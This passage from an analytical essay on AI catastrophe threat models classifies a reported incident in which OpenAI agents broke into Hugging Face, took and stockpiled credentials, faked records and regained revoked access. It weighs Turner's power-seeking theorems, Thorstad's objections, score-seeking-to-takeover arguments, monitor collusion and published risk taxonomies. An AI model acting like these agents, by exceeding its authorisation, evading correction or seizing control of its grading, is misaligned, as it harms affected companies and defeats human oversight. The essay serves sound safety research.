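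Cotra's reading is the most alarming. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she says the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Speaking for herself, she says it feels more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or peeked at answers, to a full AI takeover. She cites the number of agents, their cooperation, the length of their projects and their efforts to fake records. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of that within about six months.

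"More than halfway" is an impression that nobody has a scale to measure. Cotra also accepts that these agents weren't trying hard to hide. They left tens of thousands of readable messages on their developer's own system, and OpenAI says its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. But the agents made real progress on faking records without any wish to deceive an investigator, and agents that did want to deceive one could start from the same techniques.

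These readings conflict less than they seem to. Score-seeking is the best explanation of why the attack began. "Instrumental behaviour" describes how the agents carried it out, and would be accurate whatever their final goals were. Cotra claims that little would have to change for something much worse to happen. The behaviour of agents with no long-term aims can support that claim, since some researchers expect score-seeking itself to lead to takeover in more capable systems.

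### Classifying the Hugging Face attack

The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers as a means of getting the files on them. The company's losses were a side effect, because the plan did not require the company to lose anything. The agents would have gained as much if Hugging Face had published the files.

The evidence on resource-seeking is mixed. The agents took administrator rights and credentials without permission, and these are useful for almost any goal. They also stored credentials where others could collect them, and OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on its systems. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Yet the leading coordinator of the scorer projects seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once agents found no link to their test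 programs, which suggests that it wanted the access only for the scorer.

The agents' response to correction was also mixed. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some agents reported the loss on the board and waited. But the same day, agents were still working on another route, and obtained administrator rights over the OpenAI service that hosted the board.

The agents were honestly mistaken about the scorer, but that explains only part of the attack. Without that mistake, they would have had little reason to touch Hugging Face. Even so, breaking into the company would have been just as forbidden if the scorer had worked as they believed. The agents' reasoning has since shown that many knew they were acting outside their task, although Fortune (2026) wrote in late July, before the transcripts were public, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face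 told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That still fits most of the evidence, but trying not to cause damage does not make the intrusion permissible.

Most of the attackers are best classified as score-seeking agents that escalated recklessly. Those that collected access for the group's general use were also power-seeking in the sense used here, because the access was broad, unauthorised, lasting and useful to their goals. Nobody has shown that any of them wanted lasting control over people or institutions, so this was not strategic takeover. The damage was far from catastrophic. A larger version would be hard to classify as reckless misalignment, because that category excludes power-seeking.

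Several experiments could narrow the doubt:

- Rerun the model in a properly sealed copy of the test with the scorer's real rules in the instructions. Agents that wanted only a score should submit their flags and stop. Any that went on collecting credentials would have some other motive.
- Give the agents a way to report that a task is impossible and still be graded well. A score-seeker should use it.
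- Run the agents without a message board, to separate what each one would do alone from what it did under pressure from the others.
- Ask a copy of the model to monitor transcripts of the attack. If it hides the misconduct when reporting it would earn a better score, loyalty to other agents is a motive in its own right.

OpenAI has kept the research model's files in restricted storage, so it could still run these tests. The transcripts from July 13 to 19, which Wijk and colleagues didn't cover, would also help show how the agents intended to use administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

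### The three cases side by side

| | Replit, July 2025 | Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Means or side effect** | Losing the data was a side effect | The break-ins were a means; the organisations' losses were a side effect | The break-in was a means; the company's losses were a side effect |
| **Resources** | None gained | Access to outside systems, apparently used only for the exercise | Broad access, partly stored for other agents |
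| **Permissions** | Broke an instruction using access it already had | Allowed to attack a practice target, not real organisations | None for Hugging Face, and many agents knew it |
| **Honest mistake** | Possibly about the data, probably not about the freeze | Yes, where the model believed the target was simulated | About the scorer, not about the limits |
| **Best classification** | Reckless action | Honest mistake or reckless action, depending on the run | Reckless score-seeking, with power-seeking by some agents |
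| **Evidence that would settle it** | The model's input when it ran the command | What each model believed about its target | Reruns with the scorer's rules known, and the later transcripts |

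## Can a misaligned catastrophe happen without power-seeking?

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and the largest, the attack on Hugging Face, involved some power-seeking. Reckless misalignment requires a catastrophe without power-seeking, so it has no real example yet and might never have one. Perhaps a wrong goal can lead to catastrophe only by giving an agent reasons to seek power. If so, an agent like the one that drained the reservoir would do local damage at most, and anything much worse would be strategic takeover. Alex Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is a version of this idea, and whether it leaves room for reckless misalignment depends on its details.

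### Impact as a change in what people can attain

Turner's post *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* sets out the conjecture and builds on his definition of impact. An event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. He measures that ability by attainable utility, the best result an agent could achieve for a particular goal from its present situation. Attainable utility is the term $V^*_R$ in the POWER formula, so POWER is roughly attainable utility averaged over many goals.

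In version A of the cooling case, the drought lowers attainable utility for anyone in the town who wants to grow vegetables but raises it for a shopkeeper who wants to sell bottled water. Turner calls an event an objective catastrophe if it lowers attainable utility for nearly every goal. An asteroid that destroyed the Earth would ruin plans for both human flourishing and making paperclips. A value-specific catastrophe ruins only certain goals. If an agent valued only universes in which nobody had ever tied a shoe, tying one would be a catastrophe only for that agent.

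Turner thinks most human catastrophes are objective. After a bad event, people who still have energy, resources, time and competence can usually build a better future, so the worst thing that can happen to them is to lose those things. Even a trauma that affected only humans would count as objective, because it would also make the victims worse at pursuing other goals, such as surviving or building red cubes.

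A catastrophe in this sense is much larger than a disaster that kills thousands of people. A dam failure that killed 20,000 would barely change what humanity could achieve over the next few centuries. Turner's conjecture could therefore be true even if misaligned agents caused disasters of that size without seeking power.

One reader objected that "catastrophe" in the post seemed to mean taking control away from people more than harming them. If so, the conjecture would be close to true by definition. Turner answered that a powerful agent that helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it, and so isn't a catastrophe. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If a catastrophe is a huge loss of human power, it is unsurprising that the most likely causes are agents that want power for themselves.

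### What the conjecture claims

The conjecture is a single sentence: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Turner uses some of these terms in a technical way:

- An optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat at earning reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy also stays optimal as the agent comes to care more about the future.
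- A reward function is aligned if all its Blackwell-optimal policies do what we want.
- A class of reward functions is alignable if it contains at least one aligned function. Turner suspects that some large classes contain none, such as simple rewards based on the pixels from a webcam.
- "Unaligned" refers to the agent's effect on people. Christiano's definition, by contrast, concerns what the agent is trying to do.

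Turner argues that as long as people control the future, their long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high, so there has been no catastrophe. Turner also argues that, realistically, agents have an incentive to take that control only if it gives them power to pursue their own goals.

Turner uses two agents, Ogre and Giant, to illustrate why one agent's gain is another's loss. Both want as much power as possible. For most of its possible goals, Ogre needs resources that Giant would use or guard, so Ogre could do better without Giant. They are rivals even though their reward functions are identical, like two people who each want all the coffee. Most agents want other things besides power, but Turner thinks they usually compete for resources in the same way.

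He grants several exceptions. An agent whose best policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" agent that values hurting people for its own sake would cause a catastrophe, but not because it wanted power. An AI could also mismanage a power grid and trigger a nuclear war. He conjectures only that when a catastrophic policy is optimal, power-seeking incentives are usually the reason. He also sets aside structural risks, which arise when many people deploy similar agents.

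The power-grid exception is close to reckless misalignment, so the conjecture allows for such a catastrophe but implies that it would be unusual.

Another reader pointed out that Turner's wording can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, unaligned goals tend to cause catastrophes because of power-seeking, but other causes might still produce them if power-seeking were absent. Similarly, people teleported to the Moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but other things there would kill them even if they had it. The reader thought Turner meant the stronger claim that if a goal isn't evil and its optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason.

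Turner has proposed penalising an agent for changing its own power while it pursues its main goal. On the strong reading, an agent with no incentive to gain power would have no catastrophic policy to follow, even if its goal were wrong. On the weak reading, the penalty removes one cause of catastrophe and leaves the others. For example, the agent that drained the reservoir gained no power, so a penalty on gaining power would not have stopped it.

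### The theorem about optimal policies

The main mathematical support for the conjecture is a theorem that Turner and colleagues proved about how often the best course of action keeps options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently into any of three other outcomes. We don't know its goal, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for it. If the agent cares only about the long run, it will stay on three times out of four, because three of the four outcomes require staying on.

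We can also count without using probabilities. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the top reward in 6 of them, and one of the other three outcomes gets it in the remaining 18.

The theorem makes this general. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach, where an outcome is a pattern of states it settles into, such as one state or a repeating cycle. Suppose that $A$ contains a copy of $B$, meaning that we could turn $B$ into part of $A$ by swapping the names of some states. Suppose also that the outcomes in $A$ and $B$ share no states with the agent's other important outcomes. Then

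$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(A,\text{average}) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(B,\text{average})$$

- $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(A,\text{average})$ is the chance that, for a goal drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, some policy with the highest possible average reward ends up in $A$.
- $\geq_{\text{most}}$ compares every way of reshuffling which states get which rewards. At least as many reshufflings make the left side larger as make the right side larger.

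At the fork, $A$ contains the three outcomes on the right and $B$ contains only shutdown. Shutdown is usually a dead end, so in many environments avoiding it is optimal for most goals. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score.

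The theorem guarantees only that the larger set gets at least as many votes as the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, made the count more precise and dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to $B$ has $n$ distinct variants that lead to $A$, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $A$ as to $B$. At the fork, $n$ is 3 because we can swap shutdown's top reward with the reward for any of the other three outcomes.

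Their examples include very crude decision-makers. One has a dial numbered from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the dial is at 1. Another picks at random. A third chooses death whatever its settings, so it isn't retargetable and the result doesn't apply to it. They speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because people want to be able to direct an AI towards many tasks.

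Neither result is about people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents that care a lot about the future will gather resources at the expense of others. So the theorem supports the claim that capable agents often keep their options open, but to argue that this leads to catastrophe, one still has to argue, as with Ogre and Giant, that people would lose what the agents gained.

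### Objections to the theorem

Thorstad's main complaint is that the theorem proves the wrong thing. Concern about a takeover requires what his June 2026 paper calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some aim so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters mostly once an agent is already pursuing such an aim, because it explains why we couldn't easily stop the agent but not why it would have the aim. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even close off options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

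He then attacks the counting argument with an invented example called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten states in which the agent could settle, it would contain ten of the thirteen long-run outcomes at the fork. By the same argument, most agents would go there and stay. If that is right, we have an easy way to neutralise dangerous agents. If it is wrong because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

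Dreamland is a good objection to any argument that rests only on the number of states. It is a weaker objection to the claim that control over people and resources is useful for many goals, because that claim doesn't depend on how finely we divide up the outcomes.

Another objection is that we can learn little about what an agent will do by reshuffling its values. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most reshufflings would make him a criminal, but he would be no more dangerous than before. Similarly, training might reliably steer an AI away from most of the goals counted in the theorem.

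Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They noted that some reshufflings are more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replied that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad forms of power-seeking. Thorstad argued in 2024 that this difficulty needs its own argument. If we assume almost nothing about the designers, he wrote, we learn at most that they should use some judgement.

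In the same 2024 paper he described a "wise fool" problem, which is that many arguments for takeover assume an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. In his 2026 paper he tested this on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more drug trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and explained why.

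This is good evidence that current models understand such instructions better than the older stories assumed, but weaker evidence about how agents act. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could state the limit on their task and broke it anyway.

**Trained agents may not be optimal for any reward.** A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli's paper cites Turner's 2022 argument that capable training methods do not necessarily produce agents that are best understood as optimising their reward. Reward changes the network during training, which influences how the agent will behave in new situations, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will keep pursuing reward in them. The conjecture is about optimal policies, so it may not describe the agents that companies actually build. Retargetability is meant to extend the theory to those agents, but the link from training methods to power-seeking in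 the real world is still speculation.

These objections make strategic takeover less likely than the theorem may suggest, but they don't reduce the overall risk of catastrophe by the same amount. If capable agents seldom seek power, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from agents that do harm without seeking power, and the theorem is no reason to ignore them.

Thorstad's demand for evidence applies to reckless misalignment too. He points out that slight misalignment, such as caring a little too much about green tea, would not lead to disempowerment. The agent would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. A reckless agent would also have to care far too little about a very large harm, but this may be easier to imagine, because an agent may give no weight to a side effect, while it can hardly overlook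 human resistance during a takeover.

### Why Carlsmith focuses on power

Carlsmith doesn't claim that every catastrophe requires power-seeking. He examines one worry about AI among many, and he focuses on power-seeking rather than misalignment in general because he finds power-seeking the most salient way for unintended AI behaviour to cause an existential catastrophe. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct such a system in time.

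He also allows that a capable system could plan in pursuit of a bad objective and never consider seeking power. A more advanced version of his electrical-grid system, for example, might plan carefully to send electricity only to one town and never think of hacking into more computers. Training might favour this, because developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see. But he suspects it would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep ignoring a useful option that it understood.

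He answers the objection that most people aren't power-hungry by pointing to their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An agent that has never sought power may never have had an easy opportunity, so there is reason for caution whenever an agent seems indifferent to power.

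Carlsmith's case for focusing on power can fail in two ways. An agent may already have enough power to cause a catastrophe, or the harm may be of a kind that people can't contain even if nobody resists them.

### An agent that already has the power

Suppose a government gives an agent control of a whole country's water, and the agent drains the reservoirs to save electricity. It has gained no unauthorised power, so it hasn't sought power. Carlsmith's argument holds if people can switch the agent off at the first sign of trouble, but if the water runs out before anyone understands what is happening, thousands of people could die without the agent resisting at all.

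A defender of the conjecture could reply that an agent with a long-term goal would expect people to intervene and try to stop them. Keeping power against the will of the people who granted it is power-seeking, so the case would turn into a takeover as soon as someone tried to correct the agent. That may be right for a strategic agent. But the deaths might come before anyone tries to correct the agent, and an agent that plans only for this month's electricity bill would have less reason to resist.

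So this case is an exception to the conjecture at the scale of thousands of deaths. A permanent loss of humanity's future would be much harder to reach this way, because the survivors would still have most of their power and could change how they run the water system. The case also depends on people having given agents a lot of control with weak safeguards, which they are more likely to do when the agents seem helpful and show no interest in power.

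Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that there will be no insatiable agents such as the paperclip maximiser and that no single actor dominates the world, and asks whether several AI-related harms could still add up to an existential catastrophe. The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents and unemployment, and he suggests that they could make one another much worse. For example, AI might make fewer mistakes than people but cause larger accidents if it runs interconnected systems in which one failure brings down all the others.

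Bales compares his approach to that of NASA engineers, who study failures plausible enough to be worth preventing, and he doesn't argue that his scenario will happen. Most of the harms on his list come from misuse or social change rather than misaligned agents, so the scenario isn't reckless misalignment. Turner had also set aside such structural risks. Still, Bales offers an answer to Carlsmith's question of why people might fail to contain a harm. A society already dealing with disinformation and unemployment could be slow to notice an agent draining its reservoirs.

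By his figures, the WannaCry cyberattack cost the UK's National Health Service £92 million, less than a thousandth of the hundreds of billions of dollars that would count as a catastrophe. To reach that threshold, an isolated failure would have to be far worse than most people have seen.

### An agent with a short horizon

The theorem is about agents that care about the long run. To see how much this matters, go back to the fork and add one detail. On the right, the agent has to pass through an intermediate state before it reaches one of the three lasting outcomes. Draw every reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and let $\gamma$ be the discount rate. Multiplying both totals by $(1-\gamma)$, the agent gets $L$ if it shuts down and $(1-\gamma)H + \gamma M$ if it turns right, where $L$ is the reward for shutdown, $H$ is the reward in the intermediate state and $M$ is the best of the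 three lasting rewards. The average of $H$ is 1/2 and the average of $M$ is 3/4, so the chance that turning right is better is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \frac{3\gamma}{4} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, this probability is the 3/4 from before. When $\gamma$ is 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and is equally likely to go either way. When $\gamma$ is 0.1, the agent is only 52.5% likely to keep its options open. A short-sighted agent in this example has hardly any incentive to seek power. Turner's definition of alignment also uses policies that remain optimal as the agent cares more about the future, so such an agent is largely outside the conjecture.

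An agent's short time horizon doesn't limit how much damage its actions do. Suppose an agent has one hour to free up computing capacity, and it releases a program that copies itself from machine to machine and shuts down whatever is running. The agent meets its deadline and its run ends, but the program keeps spreading through hospitals and power stations. The agent gains no lasting control of anything, and the program doesn't benefit the agent after the hour is up.

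Self-replicating threats are the most serious challenge to Carlsmith's claim that people can contain harm that doesn't involve power-seeking. He notes that pathogens, computer viruses and self-replicating machines are closer to power-seeking agents than nuclear contamination is, although they lack the agents' intelligence. If they spread faster than people can remove them, the clean-up can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat it.

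A short horizon makes an agent unlikely to plan a takeover, but it also makes the agent more willing to do something irreversible. A far-sighted agent has some reason to leave a vase unbroken, while one that will stop caring in an hour has no such reason to preserve anything.

The chance of such a disaster depends mostly on agents' capabilities. Few assigned tasks would benefit from a pathogen or a worm, and an agent able to make one would usually have easier ways to finish its work. But releasing one seems the most credible way for an agent to cause a catastrophe without seeking power, and the catastrophe could be permanent if enough people died. Denying ordinary agents the tools and materials to make pathogens or worms would therefore do more good than watching for signs of power-seeking.

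### An incoherent agent

An agent whose errors point in no consistent direction isn't following the optimal policy for any goal, so the conjecture doesn't cover it. Hägele and colleagues expect some failures of advanced AI to be of this kind. Turner and Tadepalli's result does cover an agent that picks its actions at random, but only trivially. At the fork, a random agent avoids shutdown three times out of four because three of the four outcomes involve staying on. It isn't avoiding shutdown to achieve a goal, so it isn't seeking power in the sense used here.

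Incoherence also makes it hard to do great damage. Taking over a water utility requires many steps toward the same goal, and an agent that keeps losing track is unlikely to complete them. It could cause a catastrophe mainly if people had already put it in charge of something dangerous, or if one careless step released something that spreads. Incoherence therefore adds to the two cases above but isn't a separate route to catastrophe.

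Many of an incoherent agent's failures would also be honest mistakes, unless its incoherence is in what it cares about, for example if it takes the town's water supply into account in some runs and ignores it in others.

### From score-seeking to takeover

In July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, several AI safety researchers argued that reckless agents could end up seeking control over people without acquiring any new motive. They accepted that the agents were probably score-seekers, not schemers, but thought many people were too reassured by this.

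The researchers argue that an agent's score depends on whoever does the grading, because people can check the work, change the rules or mark the agent down. As agents become more capable, the most reliable way to get a high score will eventually be to disempower people completely so that nobody can lower it, even if people could easily have granted the score. An agent wouldn't need to hate people or care about the distant future to do this. The researchers therefore think that developers must eventually either fix this kind of misalignment or stop making the models more capable.

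A simple calculation shows when this argument is strong. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of full marks if it does the task normally, and $q$ its chance if it tries to seize control of the grading. If a failed attempt earns nothing, seizing control is the better choice only when $q > p$. On a task the agent can do, $p$ might be 0.999, and almost no takeover attempt is that reliable. On an impossible task, $p$ is close to 0, so even an attempt that will probably fail is worth making. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had mostly been working on tasks they couldn't solve.

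This suggests that impossible tasks are especially dangerous for score-seeking agents, and that giving credit for an honest report of failure would help a lot. It doesn't fully answer the researchers, who are talking about agents so capable that $q$ is close to 1. But an agent with only a few hours until grading would also need to take over within that time. Their argument is more convincing for agents that work for weeks, or that also care about their scores on future tasks. Agents that care about future scores already have a longer-term aim and are closer to schemers.

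The researchers also thought the attack was evidence about takeover in general. One of them had previously doubted that AI systems would pursue a strategy very different from anything in their training, even if it served their goals. OpenAI had presumably never rewarded its models for breaking into another company to cheat on a test, so the agents had probably extended what they learned to a new and much more serious kind of action. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because this was a hacking test and the training had rewarded probing and getting past restrictions. Breaking into a server is also much closer to that training than ruling a country would be.

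**Why they are less worried than they would be about schemers.** The researchers gave three reasons:

- A score-seeking agent has little reason to sabotage research on making later models safe.
- It is less likely to cooperate with other agents against people. A copy of the model that monitors other agents would report misconduct if reporting earned it a better score.
- It doesn't care much about people discovering its behaviour after the grading is over. Developers are therefore reasonably likely to get further warnings before anything worse happens.

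They also expected a direct takeover by score-seekers to require somewhat more capable models than a takeover by schemers.

The second reason was uncertain when they wrote, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether a copy of the model would report the attack. The agents' messages, published later, show a lot of cooperation, which weakens this reason. Even an honest monitor helps only while people can tell whether its reports are true. The researchers expect people to lose that ability once attacks become too subtle for them to identify even with AI assistance. In a later discussion, one person suggested spending around $10 million on each of a few investigations, so that a monitor could never be sure a lie would go unnoticed. That would work only if the model applied the lesson to cases that nobody investigated.

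They further worried that companies may soon rely on such models to do safety research, and that a score-seeking agent could fill that research with convincing but false successes. They also feared that if developers simply train against each bad behaviour they notice, the misbehaviour that survives will be the hardest to detect, so training could turn score-seekers into schemers.

### A stage on the way to takeover, or a separate threat

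On the strong reading of Turner's conjecture, reckless misalignment is a stage on the way to strategic takeover. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack would be worrying mainly because they show what agents might do with more ability, and a developer who reliably prevented agents from gaining power would also prevent the catastrophes. On the weak reading, reckless misalignment is a separate threat, so developers would also have to limit what agents can destroy with the access they already have, even when the agents have no interest in power.

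The argument from score-seeking makes recklessness a stage in a different way. The agent's motive stays the same and only its abilities and opportunities change, so a model could be reckless this year and its successor could attempt a takeover for the same reason. Labeling a model "only reckless" is therefore risky, because the label describes what an agent did in one case and doesn't predict what a more capable agent with the same disposition would do.

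The evidence supports different answers at different scales. For harm in the thousands of deaths, reckless misalignment is plausibly a separate threat, since agents with delegated control or access to something that spreads wouldn't need more power to cause it. For the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, power-seeking is the more likely route. Carlsmith's argument about containment supports this better than Turner's theorem, which supports it only weakly. The main exception is an agent that releases something people can't contain.

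## Where published risk taxonomies put these cases

Company risk registers and regulators' reporting forms often take their categories from a published list, and those categories limit what a later reader can learn about a case. Researchers and public bodies have published many such lists since 2023. Six of the main ones have no category for reckless misalignment, so a case like the drained reservoir has to go under another heading.

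### Organisational accidents and rogue AIs

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted catastrophic risks by the kind of cause behind them, because they wanted to identify where people could intervene. They used four categories:

- Malicious use (an intentional cause): people use AI to do widespread harm.
- AI race (a structural cause): competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it.
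- Organisational risks (an accidental cause): "accidents arising from the complexity of AIs and the organizations developing them".
- Rogue AIs (a cause internal to the AI): "the problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than we are".

Version D of the cooling case, in which the agent misreads a sensor, is an organisational accident. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such accidents to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and trace them to a weak safety culture, such as that of a company that suppresses its employees' concerns. Version C, the takeover of the water utility, belongs with rogue AIs, because Hendrycks and colleagues warn that seeking power might sometimes be "instrumentally rational" for an AI.

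Version A also fits under rogue AIs, because one of the dangers there is proxy gaming, in which an AI pursues a flawed objective to an extreme, such as a target for the cooling bill that leaves out the town's water. But the category's definition fits badly, because it concerns AIs more intelligent than people, and an agent doesn't have to be that intelligent to drain a reservoir. If managers ignored a warning that the town depended on the reservoir, the same water shortage is an organisational risk. A reckless military agent might belong under the AI race instead, where Hendrycks and colleagues worry about accidents in automated warfare that escalate before anyone can step in.

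A reader can't tell from the label "rogue AI" whether the agent wanted control. Searching for "reckless" doesn't help either, because Hendrycks and colleagues discuss recklessness by people, under malicious use. Their example is a research team that publishes a biological AI model because it could save lives, although someone else could use it to develop a weapon.

### Expected and unexpected outcomes

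Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected existing lists of AI risks and built two taxonomies to organise them. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. One taxonomy classifies risks by cause, using three variables adapted from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Slattery and colleagues could apply it to 1,480 of the risks (86%). Most of the remaining entries contained too little information or did not describe a risk.

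| Variable | Levels and their share of the coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other or unclear 20% |
| Intent: whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Intentional (expected) 35%, unintentional (unexpected) 35%, other or unclear 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

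"Intentional" here depends on what someone expected, not on what they were trying to achieve. It covers the burning of Alice's car, which Bob foresaw but, by Ward and colleagues' narrower definition, did not intend. Version A therefore never has its own code, because an agent that knew the reservoir supplied the town gets the same code as one that took over the utility, and an agent that didn't know gets the same code as one that misread a sensor.

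The definition also doesn't specify whose goal and whose expectations count. Slattery and colleagues give the example of an intentional risk in which someone programmed an AI to deceive, so the goal is a person's. Their example of an unintentional risk is an AI that picks up biases from incomplete training data, where there is no obvious goal. When an agent takes over a utility, the agent expects the result but its developer doesn't.

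Across the three variables combined, unintentional harms by AI after deployment make up 14% of the coded risks, and intentional ones make up 5%. These figures measure how often published documents describe a type of risk, so they don't show that reckless harm is almost three times as common or as likely as a takeover. Slattery and colleagues recorded nothing about likelihood or severity. The categories also don't match the two threat models, because the 14% includes ordinary errors and a reckless agent that foresees the damage belongs in the 5%. Only one person coded each risk, although the team discussed some of them, and nobody has formally tested whether independent users would agree on the codes.

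The second taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains by the type of hazard or harm, and it handles honest mistakes better. Subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that fail to perform reliably, so version D belongs there. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI systems that act in conflict with human goals or values and may use dangerous capabilities "to seek power, self-proliferate, or achieve other goals". Because it includes "other goals", it groups an agent that aims only to lower the cooling bill with the agent that seizes the utility.

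The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, also includes these categories among its taxonomies.

### Whether the AI knew

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It sorts cases by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defending against a hostile person takes different safeguards than defending against a hostile AI.

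| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and similar pressures |

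Version D is a mistake. Shah and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, causing a power cut. Version C is misalignment. Version A is misalignment if the agent knew about the town and a mistake if it didn't.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" with a "very expansive" notion of knowledge, which includes a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct. It also covers the case where training has led a model to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good and that the developer is wrong. The AI doesn't have to hide anything to count as misaligned. An agent that has learned never to check whether anyone else needs the water would probably count too, even if it never thought of the town.

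This comes closest of the six to separating reckless action from honest mistakes. But it doesn't separate reckless action from power-seeking, and its description of the AI as an adversary fits only power-seeking. An agent that drains a reservoir in full view of its operators isn't working against them. A safety team that expected an adversary might focus on detecting deception and fail to limit the pumps.

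Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan. They argue that severe harm from human mistakes is already extremely unlikely, partly because of ordinary safety engineering and partly because "severe" is a very high bar. They still list four ways to reduce AI mistakes: make the AI more capable, keep it out of situations with extreme stakes, use "shields" that check whether its actions are safe, and deploy it in stages. The last three would also restrain a reckless agent. Greater capability might not, since an agent that knows about the town and doesn't care would become better at cutting the bill.

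Some cases fall outside all four areas. Harm is part of the definition of misalignment, so an agent that overrides a lock and harms nobody isn't clearly misaligned. The definition of a mistake refers to "a short sequence of outputs", so unknowingly draining a reservoir over three months may not qualify. Shah and colleagues accept such gaps, calling the areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and saying explicitly that they are not a categorisation.

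### Malfunctions and loss of control

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, with advice from experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated. They group risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions have two parts:

- Reliability challenges are failures "such as fabricating information, producing flawed code, and giving misleading advice". AI agents make these failures more dangerous because people have less chance to step in before any harm occurs.
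- Loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

Version D is a reliability failure. Version C is loss of control only if nobody can get the utility back. If the town's engineers could restore their access by replacing a control computer, they would have a clear path to regaining control, although the agent would still have been power-seeking.

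Version A is a malfunction that fits neither part. The company can switch the agent off at any time, so nobody has lost control of it. The agent also made no error of fact or skill, and it cut the bill as the company had asked.

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This definition includes the agent in version A, but they discuss misalignment as a possible route to loss of control, so a reader could conclude that a misaligned agent is dangerous only if it escapes control.

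The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) partly solves this problem by distinguishing "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which they don't. Suppose a country hands its water system to an agent and dismisses the engineers who knew how to run it. If the agent then drained the reservoirs, there might be nobody able to take over in time, even though the agent had not resisted. That would be passive loss of control. The drought in version A still wouldn't qualify, because the company can close the intake.

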